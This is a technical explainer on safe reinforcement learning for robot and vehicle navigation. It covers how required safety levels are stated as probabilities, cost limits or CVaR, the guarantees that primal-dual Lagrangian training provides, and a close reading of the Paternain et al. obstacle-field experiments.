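# Navigation tasks as a test of reinforcement learning policies that adapt to a required safety level

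## What a required safety level is, and what it means to adapt to one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Safe reinforcement learning also requires some danger, such as collisions, to stay within a limit that a person sets in advance. Limits differ between jobs, so it matters whether a program adjusts its behaviour when the limit changes. Researchers often study this in simulated navigation, where a robot or vehicle travels to a goal among hazards.

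### A robot crossing a room

For example, a wheeled robot might have to cross a room ten metres wide. A patch of wet floor, where its wheels can slip, lies halfway along the straight route. The patch extends one metre along the route and two metres across it. The robot drives at half a metre per second and picks a new command ten times a second, so the straight route takes 200 decisions, 20 of them on the wet patch.

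The robot's control program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. The state is the set of facts that bear on the next decision. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives location, speed and direction as examples. An action is a command such as accelerating, braking or turning. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. After every action the environment returns a reward, a number that is higher when the robot makes progress. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return.

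Most methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives a rule of thumb that γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to looking about T steps ahead. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 means looking about two seconds ahead, or one metre of travel for the robot in the room. If the same discount applies to accidents, a slip 100 steps away weighs about 0.6% as much as a slip now, so a limit on discounted danger mostly limits danger in the near future.

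A continuous quantity can take any value in a range. The robot's position is continuous, so it can stand at any point on the floor, whereas a simpler simulation would move it between the squares of a grid. Actions can be continuous too. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, steer a wheeled robot at any speed from −0.2 to 0.6 metres per second and any turn rate up to 90 degrees per second. Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023), in *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, simulate an unmanned boat that moves through continuous space but has only nine actions, each combining one of three accelerations with one of three turn rates.

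An agent with nine actions can score each one and take the best, but that search is hard over a continuum of actions. Many methods therefore have the policy produce the action directly, typically by drawing it at random from a bell curve whose centre the network sets. Because a bell curve has tails, the policy will occasionally issue a command far from the centre, which is one reason to state safety as a probability instead of a certainty.

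### Separating danger from reward

A designer can try to keep the robot off the wet patch by subtracting points for every step it spends there, but must choose how many. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, point out that no simple relation connects the size of such a penalty to the resulting probability of staying safe. The robot drives through the patch if the penalty is too small, and a very large penalty may keep it safe only because it never reaches the goal.

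The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, avoids the guesswork by keeping two accounts. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, where those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the total. In the most common version, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, place first among seven, the problem reads:

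maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, and E is the average over many runs. If c is 1 on the wet patch and 0 elsewhere, and later costs are not discounted, the left side of the constraint is the average number of steps per run on the wet patch.

### Three ways to state the level

A required safety level can be a probability. Paternain and colleagues call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays in a safe set of states throughout the run. For the robot in the room, δ = 0.05 means that the robot never touches the wet patch in at least 95% of runs. The definition doesn't limit how long the robot stays on the patch in the remaining runs.

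The level can instead be a cost limit, the d of the CMDP. This limit applies only to the average total cost, not to how the cost is spread over runs. For example, a robot meets a limit of 10 if it tosses a coin at the start, then drives through the patch on heads and goes around it on tails.

Or the level can be a degree of risk aversion. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average outcome over the worst fraction β of cases. Rank 100 runs by return: with β = 0.1, CVaR is the average of the ten worst, and with β = 1 it is the plain average. In symbols it is (1/β) ∫₀^β Z_u du, where Z_u is the return that a fraction u of runs fall below. Choi and colleagues train their robot to do well by this measure, and a smaller β gives a more cautious policy. (Notation varies. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, write the parameter the other way round, so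 that values near 1 are the cautious ones.)

CVaR can also have its own limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes constraints that cap the average loss in the worst share of cases, and mentions robot navigation with a cap on cumulative collision risk. Without a cap, β adjusts how cautious the policy is but doesn't specify a collision rate. Choi's robot loses 10 points for a collision and gains 10 for reaching the goal, while Lin's boat loses 50 and gains 100, so setting β to 0.25 need not produce the same caution in both.

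The room example shows that these levels are not interchangeable. Suppose one policy drives straight through the wet patch in every run. A second goes around it, but in one run out of 100 it slips in and gets stuck there for 1,000 steps. A third also goes around it, but gets stuck for 1,000 steps in one run out of 20.

| Policy | Probability that the whole run is safe | Average unsafe steps per run | Average unsafe steps in the worst 5% of runs |
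|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Goes round, stuck in 1 run of 100 | 0.99 | 10 | 200 |
| Goes round, stuck in 1 run of 20 | 0.95 | 50 | 1,000 |

The straight driver and the robot that rarely gets stuck both meet an expected-cost limit of 25. If the requirement is instead a 0.95 probability that the whole run is safe, both robots that go round meet it, but the straight driver fails because it never has a safe run. Only the straight driver meets a limit of 25 on the average cost of the worst 5% of runs.

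Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that a CMDP permits a violation in every run as long as the amount of violation stays under the threshold. They consider this unsuitable for driving, where a single collision is unacceptable. Sootla and colleagues also object to averages. A car that keeps to its lane "on average" can still cause a catastrophe, and landing a plane safely with probability 0.99 may not be enough. They require the accumulated cost to stay within its budget with probability one. The straight driver meets even this requirement when the budget is 25, because its cost is exactly 20 in every run.

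The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the two kinds of constraint. A limit of 0.05 expected unsafe steps therefore guarantees whole-run safety of 0.95. The reverse is not true, as the example of the robot that gets stuck in one run out of 20 shows. A limit of 1 or more guarantees nothing about whole-run safety, because no probability exceeds 1 anyway. *SteinGate* (2026), which tests a training method on the Safety Gymnasium collection of simulated tasks, uses cost limits of 10, 25 and 40. Where one unit of cost means one unsafe step, these limits do not restrict the chance of a violation.

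Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried training directly on the probability of staying safe and found that learning tended to stall. They suspect the feedback is too sparse, because each run is only labeled safe or unsafe as a whole. For their humanoid robot and small drone, they went back to a cumulative cost, designed so that meeting its limit implies the desired probability (almost exactly, if they discount the cost). They state that the two formulations are "not equivalent".

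### Safe at each step, safe for the whole run

A safety probability must also specify the duration it covers. If the robot is safe at each step with probability 0.999, and the steps are independent, its chance of staying safe throughout a 100-step run is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. Over 1,000 steps, the chance falls to about 0.37. To stay safe for all 1,000 steps with probability 0.999, the robot would need a failure chance of roughly one in a million at each step.

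A per-step figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the controller acts. The simulated drone of Mestres and colleagues makes 100 decisions a second, so its 1,000-step episode lasts only ten seconds.

Treating violations at different steps as independent is usually a poor simplification in navigation, because a robot that is on the wet patch now will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. When violations are concentrated in a few runs, more of the other runs have none. Without any assumption about dependence, per-step safety of 0.999 is compatible with whole-run safety anywhere from 0.90 to 0.999 over 100 steps, and from 0 to 0.999 over 1,000. Paternain and colleagues define safety over the whole trajectory, and note that this definition is stricter than one that treats each state separately.

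### What "adapt" can mean

The abstract by Paternain and colleagues describes an algorithm "capable of dynamically adapting the policy to the environment and the required safety levels". This adaptation happens during training. A person sets the safety level, 0.999 for every obstacle in their experiment, and the algorithm searches for the trade-off between speed and safety that suits it. The algorithm gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls when the policy satisfies it with room to spare. Training that alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers is called a primal-dual method. Nobody has to guess how many points to deduct for a wet step, but the finished policy is trained for one safety level, and a different level requires new training. The policies in the *SteinGate* experiments adapt in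 the same sense. They are trained separately for limits of 25 and 40, and settle below the limit in each case.

A much stronger claim is that one trained policy can adapt to a new level without retraining. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, feed the cost limit to the policy as an input alongside the state. Their motivating case is a self-driving car that moves between an empty highway and a crowded city. Stricter limits usually lower the reward, so a car that always drove by the city's limit would waste time on the highway. Training a separate policy for every limit would also work, but it would require a lot of data. Choi and colleagues also condition the policy on an input, β, which a user can change while the robot is in service. Level-conditioned policies can be tested by freezing the network, changing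 the level, and measuring whether the danger changes with it. The test is most informative at levels that were absent from training, because a network can take the level as an input without its behavior depending much on it.

In a third usage, the policy changes how cautious it is during a run. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining safety budget to the state. It starts at the limit and shrinks with every cost, and the policy receives a heavy penalty once the budget falls below zero. If the robot in the room has a budget of 25 and uses 20 crossing the wet patch, it has 5 left and must go round the next one. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, also track a budget step by step and use it to rule out actions whose future cost would exceed what remains. They show that subtracting each cost from the budget is enough when actions have certain outcomes, but not when chance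 plays a part, in which case they track a different quantity. The starting budget can also serve as an adjustable safety level. Sootla and colleagues vary it at random during training to get one policy for a range of budgets.

The safety level can also change in response to sensed danger. Lin's boat sets its CVaR parameter to the distance from the nearest obstacle divided by ten metres, and to 1 when nothing is within ten metres. At 2.5 metres the parameter is 0.25, so the boat evaluates each action by the worst quarter of its predicted outcomes. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of very small drones, describes a similar scheme in which the drone forecasts its own uncertainty and flies fast in open space and cautiously in clutter.

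Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, argue that a fixed risk setting β cannot respond when conditions change. They also criticize methods that vary β, because these depend on a hand-made rule and on sensors that detect the danger, and a distance sensor does not detect a current under the boat. They add that training typically holds β constant within each episode, so the policy gets little practice at the changes it must make once deployed.

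Another problem with counting the boat's behaviour as adaptation to a required level is that nobody sets a level. The boat becomes more careful near rocks whether its owner would tolerate one collision in ten trips or one in ten thousand. Varying its caution during a run is useful and may well prevent collisions, but that alone is not evidence that the boat can meet a safety level set from outside.

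### Why navigation

Navigation suits these questions because an experimenter can mark the hazards on a map and see how the agent deals with them. It is usually clear whether the robot entered a hazard, such as a wet patch.

A more cautious route is also longer. In the room, the direct route is 10 metres long. A route along the very edge of the patch is about 10.2 metres, one with a margin of half a metre is 10.5, and one with a full metre is nearly 10.9. Paternain and colleagues similarly describe how difficult an obstacle is by how far the agent must deviate from its straight line to avoid it. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) tests drones in corridors 30 metres long with moving obstacles. It measures path efficiency, which compares the distance flown with the straight line, and average and minimum clearance, which record how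 near the drone came to hitting something. A stricter level should produce a longer path and a wider margin, and the change should usually be visible in a plot of the route as well.

The task is also close to real uses. Choi and colleagues argue that a navigating robot should be risk-averse because it can injure people and damage itself or other robots, and because no model of a complicated environment is accurate. They are just as concerned about a robot too cautious to go through a narrow passage. Brahmanage and Kumar take their example from the Singapore Strait, where a program cannot learn to steer ships by trial and error in real traffic, so it has to learn from records of past voyages.

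This does not work on every map. If the patch were in a corner of the room, the fastest route would already avoid it, and a policy that ignored its safety level would look the same as one that obeyed it. Even with the patch in the middle, raising the limit from 25 to 40 would not change the robot's best route, because the straight route has a cost of only 20. A change of level can alter the path only if the cost of some attractive route lies between the old and new limits.

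## What theory guarantees when a safety level is demanded

Paternain and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training can produce a policy that meets a required safety level when that level is a probability of 1 − δ of staying safe for the whole run. They replace this probability with an average that a learning program can work with, and show how the program can find the right penalty for danger by itself.

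### Why whole-run safety is hard to train on

Whole-run safety is easy to measure by running the policy 1,000 times and counting the runs without a violation. It is harder to improve, because the probabilities of moving from one state to another are unknown, so the program cannot calculate how a small change to the policy would alter the count. With ordinary rewards, the program uses the policy gradient, a formula that estimates from sampled runs which way to adjust the policy. The usual formula depends on the return being a sum over steps, which lets the program credit each action with the rewards that follow it. Whole-run safety is instead a product over steps, equal to 1 if every step is safe and 0 otherwise.

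Chen and colleagues later derived a gradient for this product. It weights every action by the safety of the entire run, including the steps before the action, because one early violation makes the whole run unsafe. The simplest estimate from a single run is therefore zero whenever the run contains a violation, so an untrained policy that nearly always hits something would get almost no guidance. They ease this problem by estimating the chance of staying safe from the current step onwards, which lets the policy learn from the steps up to the violation.

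### Average safety with a margin

The replacement chosen by Paternain and colleagues is the average, over all steps of the run, of the probability of being safe at that step:

U(θ) = (1/(T+1)) Σₜ P(sₜ is safe)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and t runs from 0 to T, so there are T + 1 steps. Each probability is the expected value of a number that is 1 when the robot is safe and 0 when it is not. Average safety therefore has the same form as an ordinary return, so standard reinforcement learning methods can increase it.

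It is also a much weaker requirement. The robot that always drives straight through the wet patch has an average safety of 0.9. Paternain and colleagues compensate by raising the required average from 1 − δ to 1 − δ/(T+1).

The proof that this is enough takes a few lines. If average safety is at least 1 − δ/(T+1), the chance of being unsafe at a step is at most δ/(T+1) on average, and the T + 1 chances add up to at most δ. By the union bound, the chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that sum:

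P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ Σₜ P(sₜ is unsafe) ≤ (T+1) · δ/(T+1) = δ

The steps need not be independent. For δ = 0.1 and 100 time steps, average safety must reach 1 − 0.1/100 = 0.999, which allows an average of one unsafe step per ten runs. For 1,000 steps, it must reach 0.9999.

The allowed failure probabilities also add up across hazards. Paternain and colleagues set a separate safety level for each obstacle, so a level of 0.999 for each of five obstacles guarantees a probability of at least 0.995 of avoiding all five.

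This margin can require far more safety than the person who set the level wanted. The union bound is exact only if an unsafe run never has more than one unsafe step. Suppose the robot in the room spends 20 steps on the wet patch whenever it enters. To average 0.1 wet steps per run, it can enter the patch in only one run out of 200, so its whole-run safety must be 0.995, although only 0.9 was required. The theorem also assumes that some policy achieves whole-run safety of 1 − δ/(T+1), or 0.999 in the 100-step example, and such a policy may not exist.

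*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) avoids the margin by giving the policy a memory. One extra bit records whether the run has been safe so far, and another equals 1 only at the first violation. The second bit adds up to 1 over an unsafe run, however long the violation lasts, and to 0 over a safe one, so its expected total is exactly the probability of an unsafe run. This works even for runs with no fixed end, but the training method needs a model of how the system moves.

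Under an exact whole-run requirement, further violations carry no penalty once a run counts as unsafe, so an optimiser may use up its allowance δ to reduce cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that break the constraint for this reason. In one test environment, their unsafe runs had an average cost of 0.96, against 16.38 for their safe runs. The paper proposes optimising only the performance of safe runs. This raised the average cost of unsafe runs to 6.85, so breaking the constraint saved much less, and left the cost of safe runs almost unchanged at 16.23.

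### Discounting and the margin

Tasks without a fixed end usually need a discount factor γ, and then a late accident barely counts. Paternain and colleagues can still guarantee safety up to a chosen step T, but the discount-weighted average of safety must reach

1 − δ(1 − γ)γᵀ

Every step up to T has a weight of at least γᵀ, so a tight enough limit on the weighted sum also limits the unweighted sum over those steps. The guarantee does not cover later steps.

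Their simulation uses γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.001. A guarantee up to step 100 would require an average of 1 − 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.0059, or about 0.9999997. A 100-step task without discounting would require 0.99999, so discounting reduces the permitted danger by a factor of about 30. Extending the guarantee to step 200 reduces it by a further factor of about 170.

Mestres and colleagues discount the safety cost in runs of fixed length because training works better that way. They calculate what happens to the guarantee if the per-step allowance stays at δ/(T+1). The whole-run guarantee falls from 1 − δ to 1 − κδ, where

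κ = (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / ((T+1)(1 − γ)γᵀ)

For 100 steps and δ = 0.1, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives κ ≈ 1.7 and a guarantee of about 0.83. With γ = 0.95, κ is about 32 and no guarantee remains. Dividing the allowance by κ restores the original level but makes the constraint stricter.

### A price on danger

To train a policy under these constraints, Paternain and colleagues combine reward and safety into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

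L(θ, λ) = V(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ (Uᵢ(θ) − cᵢ)

V is the expected return. For each hazard i, it is convenient here to let Uᵢ be the expected number of safe steps and cᵢ the required number, both discounted if the rewards are. The Lagrange multiplier λᵢ is never negative. For fixed multipliers, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward

r_λ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σᵢ λᵢ (1[s avoids hazard i] − qᵢ)

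where the bracket is 1 if the state avoids the hazard and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ is the required average safety, such as 0.999. The qᵢ terms are the same whatever the robot does, so in effect each step in hazard i costs λᵢ points.

The algorithm adjusts this price after each round of training:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η(Uᵢ(θ) − cᵢ))

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier moves. (The paper's pseudocode for the faster version of the algorithm has a plus sign in place of the first minus, which would make danger cheaper after a violation. The equation in its main text is correct.)

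Suppose the robot in the room loses one point per step. The straight route takes 200 steps, 20 of them wet, and a route with half a metre of clearance takes 210. The robot drives straight through if the penalty for each wet step is below 0.5 points, and goes round if it is above 0.5. Now suppose the limit is an average of 10 wet steps per run, with η = 0.02. The multiplier starts at zero, so the robot drives through and exceeds the limit by 10, which raises the multiplier by 0.2. After three such updates the multiplier is 0.6 and the robot goes round.

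Training the policy fully between multiplier updates is slow. A faster version makes one small change to the policy and one to the multipliers after every run. In theory, the policy should then change much faster than the multipliers, but the step sizes in the simulation are 0.1 for the policy and 0.05 for the multipliers.

### When the right price exists

For any multipliers, the maximum value of L is at least as large as the best return possible under the constraints, because L adds either a bonus or nothing to the return of a policy that meets every constraint. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that make this upper bound as low as possible. The duality gap is the difference between that lowest bound and the true optimum. If the gap were large, even the lowest bound would be well above the reward a safe policy can earn.

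Paternain and colleagues prove that their problem has no duality gap if the agent may use any policy, although many optimisation problems of this complexity do have one. This holds because policies can be mixed. If one policy earns 10 points with an average safety of 0.9 and another earns 6 with 0.99, some third policy earns 8 with 0.945. The graph of the best reward against the required average safety is therefore concave, so at any safety level a straight line can touch the graph without cutting through it, and the steepness of that line is the multiplier.

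The first condition, known as Slater's condition, is that some policy must do strictly better than every requirement. If no policy can meet the requirements, the multiplier keeps growing, as Cordiano and colleagues point out for their version of the algorithm.

The class of policies also has to be rich. A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly, but suppose it can approximate any of them with an error of at most ε, where the error is the total difference in action probabilities in the worst state. The duality gap is then at most

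(B + ‖λ‖₁) ε/(1 − γ)

where B is the largest possible reward per step and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. With γ = 0.95, the last factor multiplies the error by 20. If rewards are at most 1, the multipliers add up to 4, and ε is 0.01, the gap is at most 1, compared with a maximum return of 20.

The hardest condition to check is that, for every setting of the multipliers, training finds a policy whose score is close to the best possible. Training by small improvements can get stuck, for example when every slight change to a route makes it worse but a completely different route would be better. Paternain and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because such training methods perform well in practice, but a user cannot easily confirm that it holds for a particular robot.

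If all of this holds, the number of multiplier updates needed is at most the squared distance from the starting multipliers to the optimal ones, divided by 2η times the desired accuracy, where η is the step size. For a multiplier that starts at 0 and has an optimum of 2, a step size of 0.05 and an accuracy of 0.1 give a limit of 400 updates, each following a full round of training.

Multipliers also give a limit on how much reward the detour through averages can waste. Let P* be the best return under the whole-run requirement, and P̂ the best return when average safety must reach 1 − δ/(T+1). Chen and colleagues prove that

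P̂ ≤ P* ≤ P̂ + λ̂ δT/(T+1)

where λ̂ is the optimal multiplier on average safety. The left side holds because every policy that meets the stricter average also meets the whole-run requirement. For the right side, note that a (1 − δ)-safe policy always has an average safety of at least 1 − δ. Relaxing the required average from 1 − δ/(T+1) to 1 − δ is a change of δT/(T+1), and the return can grow by at most λ̂ per unit of relaxation.

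With δ = 0.1 and 100 steps, the loss is at most 0.099λ̂. Because λ̂ also depends on δ and can be large when safety is hard to achieve, a stricter level does not necessarily make the loss vanish. The bound assumes that the policy class can represent any policy. In Chen's navigation simulations, training directly on the whole-run probability earned more reward at the same measured safety, and the bound was sometimes loose.

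### When no fixed price gives the right policy

The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues concerns the value of the dual problem and does not establish that the policy is safe when training stops. At a multiplier of 0.6, the robot in the room goes round the water and has no wet steps, against a limit of 10. The multiplier then falls to 0.4, the robot drives through the water again, and the multiplier returns to 0.6. This cycle repeats, so training can stop on a policy that exceeds the limit.

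Averaged over these rounds, the robot meets its limit of 10 wet steps exactly. But someone who stops training and installs the latest policy gets a robot that takes either 20 wet steps in every run or none at all. The best policy takes each route half the time, but no multiplier makes it the only top-scoring policy. At a multiplier of exactly 0.5, the two routes score equally well, and so does every mixture of them.

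*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be solved by any fixed weights. Its example has three locations. From the central one the agent must move to one of two outposts, and from an outpost it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time at each outpost and otherwise as much as possible in the centre. Tossing a fair coin at every decision solves this, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

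Suppose the agent earns one point per step in the centre and λ₁ or λ₂ points per step at the outposts. If both weights are below 1, it returns to the centre as often as it can, which is half the time and too often. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, it stays at that outpost forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, so maximising points does not single out the right one. The duality gap is still zero, because weights of 1 and 1 give the correct optimal value of one third, but the weights and the value do not determine the policy.

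This is likely to be common, because an ordinary decision problem with one fixed reward always has an optimal policy without randomness, whereas constrained problems often need random choices. When the best policy under the constraint is random, at least two policies must tie for best under the fixed reward. The primal-dual method of Chen and colleagues, which uses the whole-run probability directly, has a similar limitation. They prove that safety reaches 1 − δ on average over the successive policies, but any one of them may fall short. Cordiano and colleagues argue that their algorithm ends with a single policy that meets the requirement, but their proof relies on the risk of successive policies settling to a limit, which does not happen when the policies keep alternating.

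Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by letting the multipliers keep changing while the robot works. They train one policy that takes both the state and the multipliers as inputs, over a range of multiplier values. As the robot runs, a simple calculation raises the multiplier for any requirement that has fallen short so far and lowers it for any that has been exceeded. Each multiplier therefore records the accumulated shortfall. In the three-location example, the shortfall in time at one outpost grows until the policy sends the robot there.

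The long-run averages are then guaranteed to meet every requirement with probability one, and the reward to stay within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B now bounds how far any single reading can be from its requirement. The guarantee again assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists and that the policy used is optimal for each setting of the multipliers. In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. Ordinary primal-dual training could also continue during operation, but the policy would have to relearn its behaviour after every switch, which took about 8,000 rollouts in the three-location example.

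During training, the required average only adds a constant to the reward, so it does not affect what the policy learns. It matters only in the calculation that runs during operation, so in principle a user could change it without retraining, as long as the multipliers stay within the range that training covered. The change would not take effect at once, because the multipliers need time to adjust. A long-run average is also a poor way to limit collisions, because if the robot in the room has gone round the patch on recent trips, its multiplier is low and it may drive through on the next one.

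*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds a record of past costs to the state. Sootla and colleagues combined such a record with an unlimited penalty for exceeding the cost budget. The newer paper uses a bounded penalty, which makes it possible to limit both the total violation and the regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy).

### Training, new levels and new environments

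None of the primal-dual guarantees ensures that the robot is safe while it learns. The multipliers usually start at zero, so the robot is initially not penalized for entering hazards. Its violations, which are harmless in a simulator, then push the multipliers up.

Mestres and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds during training. At each update, they consider only policy changes that keep the estimated violation from growing, and choose the one closest to the change that would most improve the reward. If the first policy is safe, any later violation stays, with high probability, below a limit that depends on errors in the estimates.

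Their formula requires about 530 million runs for each update of a network with 100,000 parameters, assuming an error tolerance of 0.1, gradient estimates between −1 and 1, and a one-in-a-million chance of failure per update. They acknowledge that their experiments do not meet this requirement. Their robots' low violation rates are useful evidence about the method, but the theorem does not explain them.

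Paternain and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the safety level used in training. The final multiplier gives some information about nearby levels, because it is the rate at which reward would rise if the requirement were slightly looser, but it does not identify the actions that would earn the extra reward. Algorithms that take the safety level as an input need separate guarantees.

The guarantee also does not carry over to a different environment, because the probabilities in the proof are those of the environment where the policy trained. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the robot may slide into the patch from a route that was safe in simulation. The multipliers will not adjust to this, because they are fixed once ordinary primal-dual training ends.

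### A safe plan at every moment, and an unsafe trip

A robot that revises its route as it travels can violate its required safety level overall, even if each route it chooses meets that level. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) gives an example in which the permitted collision probability is 0.3 and the robot does not know exactly where the obstacles are. The robot first selects a path that just meets the limit, with most of the risk at the first obstacle. After passing that obstacle without a collision, it recalculates the risk. The new calculation leaves out the risk already taken, so the robot switches to a riskier path whose remaining risk is again just under 0.3.

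If each of the two stages has a collision risk of 0.3, the chance of getting through both safely is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The policy therefore has a 0.51 chance of colliding somewhere on the trip, even though every plan it follows is within the limit. With five such stages, the chance of a collision would be 0.83.

This is consistent with the union-bound proof, which covers the whole run under a policy, including any route changes the policy makes, but it means that checking each new plan against the required level is not enough. Axelrod and colleagues require the robot to add the risk it has already taken to the expected risk of the rest of the trip, and to keep the total within the original limit. In their example, a robot that has used nearly all of its 0.3 limit at the first obstacle would have to stay on the cautious path.

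Axelrod and colleagues also require the limit to hold for every sequence of observations, which rules out policies that meet it only by averaging over chance events. Suppose a robot tosses a coin and takes a path with 1.5 times the permitted risk on heads and half the permitted risk on tails. Its average risk equals the limit, but after heads it follows a path whose known risk is too high. This rule would often forbid the kind of coin toss that solves many constrained problems most efficiently.

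The same accounting matters for any policy that accepts a new safety level during a trip. If an operator enters "0.95 safe" halfway through, the number could apply to the rest of the trip or to the whole trip. If it applies to the whole trip, the policy also needs to know how much risk the robot has already taken.

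## The two-dimensional obstacle-field experiments

Paternain and colleagues test their method on a flat 10-by-10 square with five obstacles of different shapes and sizes. An agent has to reach a goal near the bottom right corner, at (8.5, 1.5), without touching any obstacle. This experiment is the only evidence for the abstract's phrase about adapting to "the required safety levels". Several later papers use the same kind of map.

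### The 2019 experiment

The agent's state is its two coordinates. Its action is a movement drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 0.5 in each direction. The centre of the curve depends on the agent's position through a set of radial basis functions, which are bumps that are each highest at one point of the map and fade with distance. The bumps have a width of 0.5 and stand 0.25 apart, so it takes about 1,700 of them to cover the square. Training assigns a movement to each bump, and the centre of the curve is a blend of the movements assigned to the bumps around the agent.

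The reward at each step is minus the squared distance to the goal, so it is −100 at a distance of ten units and −1 at one unit. Each obstacle has its own constraint, with a required safety level of 0.999, and its own Lagrange multiplier. Training uses the faster version of the algorithm and lasts 40,000 iterations, each with one run. Every 4,000 iterations, Paternain and colleagues evaluate the policy 500 times.

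Mean safety reaches the required level for all five obstacles after about 10,000 iterations, but the reward levels off only after about 25,000. In between, the agent finds better routes without becoming less safe, so stopping training then would give a safe policy that collects less reward. The policy does not swing between unsafe and overcautious routes, unlike the robot in the room, which does so when its multiplier crosses 0.5. This is probably because an agent in open space can widen its detour gradually, whereas the robot had only two routes.

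### Ranking the obstacles

The multipliers end at different values. The lowest, 1.128, belongs to a round obstacle in the centre of the map, which the agent can pass with a slight detour. The highest, 2.835, belongs to a rectangle close to the goal, which forces the agent well off its straight line. The order of those two is obvious from the map. The multipliers also rank the obstacle plotted in cyan as slightly harder than the one plotted in orange, which is not obvious by eye.

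To check the ranking, Paternain and colleagues remove one obstacle at a time and retrain the policy. Reward rises most when they remove the rectangle and least when they remove the central circle, consistent with the multipliers.

This agreement was not guaranteed, because a multiplier measures the points lost per unsafe step avoided, while removing an obstacle recovers all the points lost to the detour. In the room with the wet patch, the detour loses 10 points and avoids 20 wet steps, so the multiplier is 0.5. If the patch were half as long in the direction of travel, the detour would still lose about 10 points but would avoid only 10 wet steps. The multiplier would double to 1, yet drying the floor would still save 10 points. When obstacles differ in size, the one with the higher multiplier does not always lose the agent more points.

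### Fixed weights

Paternain and colleagues also train the agent with ordinary penalties, using a single fixed weight for all five obstacles. When they set the weight to the circle's final multiplier, 1.128, the agent does not reach the required safety level even on average. With the rectangle's multiplier, 2.835, it is safe but earns less reward than the primal-dual policy, presumably because it stays too far from the four easier obstacles.

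This is good evidence that those two weights are worse than five tailored ones, but a single weight between them, such as 2, might have been safe at a smaller loss of reward. The comparison also does not show that the weights have to change during training. One could test this by training a policy with each obstacle's weight fixed from the start at its final multiplier. If that policy did equally well, the benefit of the primal-dual method would be finding the five weights, which would still save a designer a lot of trial and error.

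The policy with the lower weight may also have faced a stricter test than the others. Paternain and colleagues plot a single safety value for that policy, covering all the obstacles, against the same 0.999 line. The primal-dual policy only has to meet 0.999 for each obstacle separately, or 0.995 for all five together.

### What the 0.999 refers to

The proof that average safety implies safety throughout a run requires a margin and, with discounting, a time horizon. Paternain and colleagues mention neither when they describe the experiment. They give 0.999 as the level in each constraint and draw it as the target in their plots, so they may have trained without the margin.

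Without it, the guarantee is weak. With a discount factor of 0.95, a plain requirement of 0.999 allows 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02 discounted unsafe steps per run. By the union bound, the chance of touching the obstacle by step T is at most 0.02/0.95ᵀ. This guarantees a safety of 0.944 up to step 20, but gives no guarantee from step 77 onwards.

Paternain and colleagues do not define the safety they measure, so their plots do not establish whether it is scored by run or by step. The plots show the mean over 500 evaluations and a band of one standard deviation, which narrows during training until it lies entirely within the requirement. If each evaluation scored 1 for a run that avoids the obstacle and 0 otherwise, a single failure would give a mean of 0.998 and a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the band could meet the requirement only if all 500 runs were safe. The gradual narrowing fits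 better with a score for the share of safe steps in each run, which is also the quantity that the algorithm constrains.

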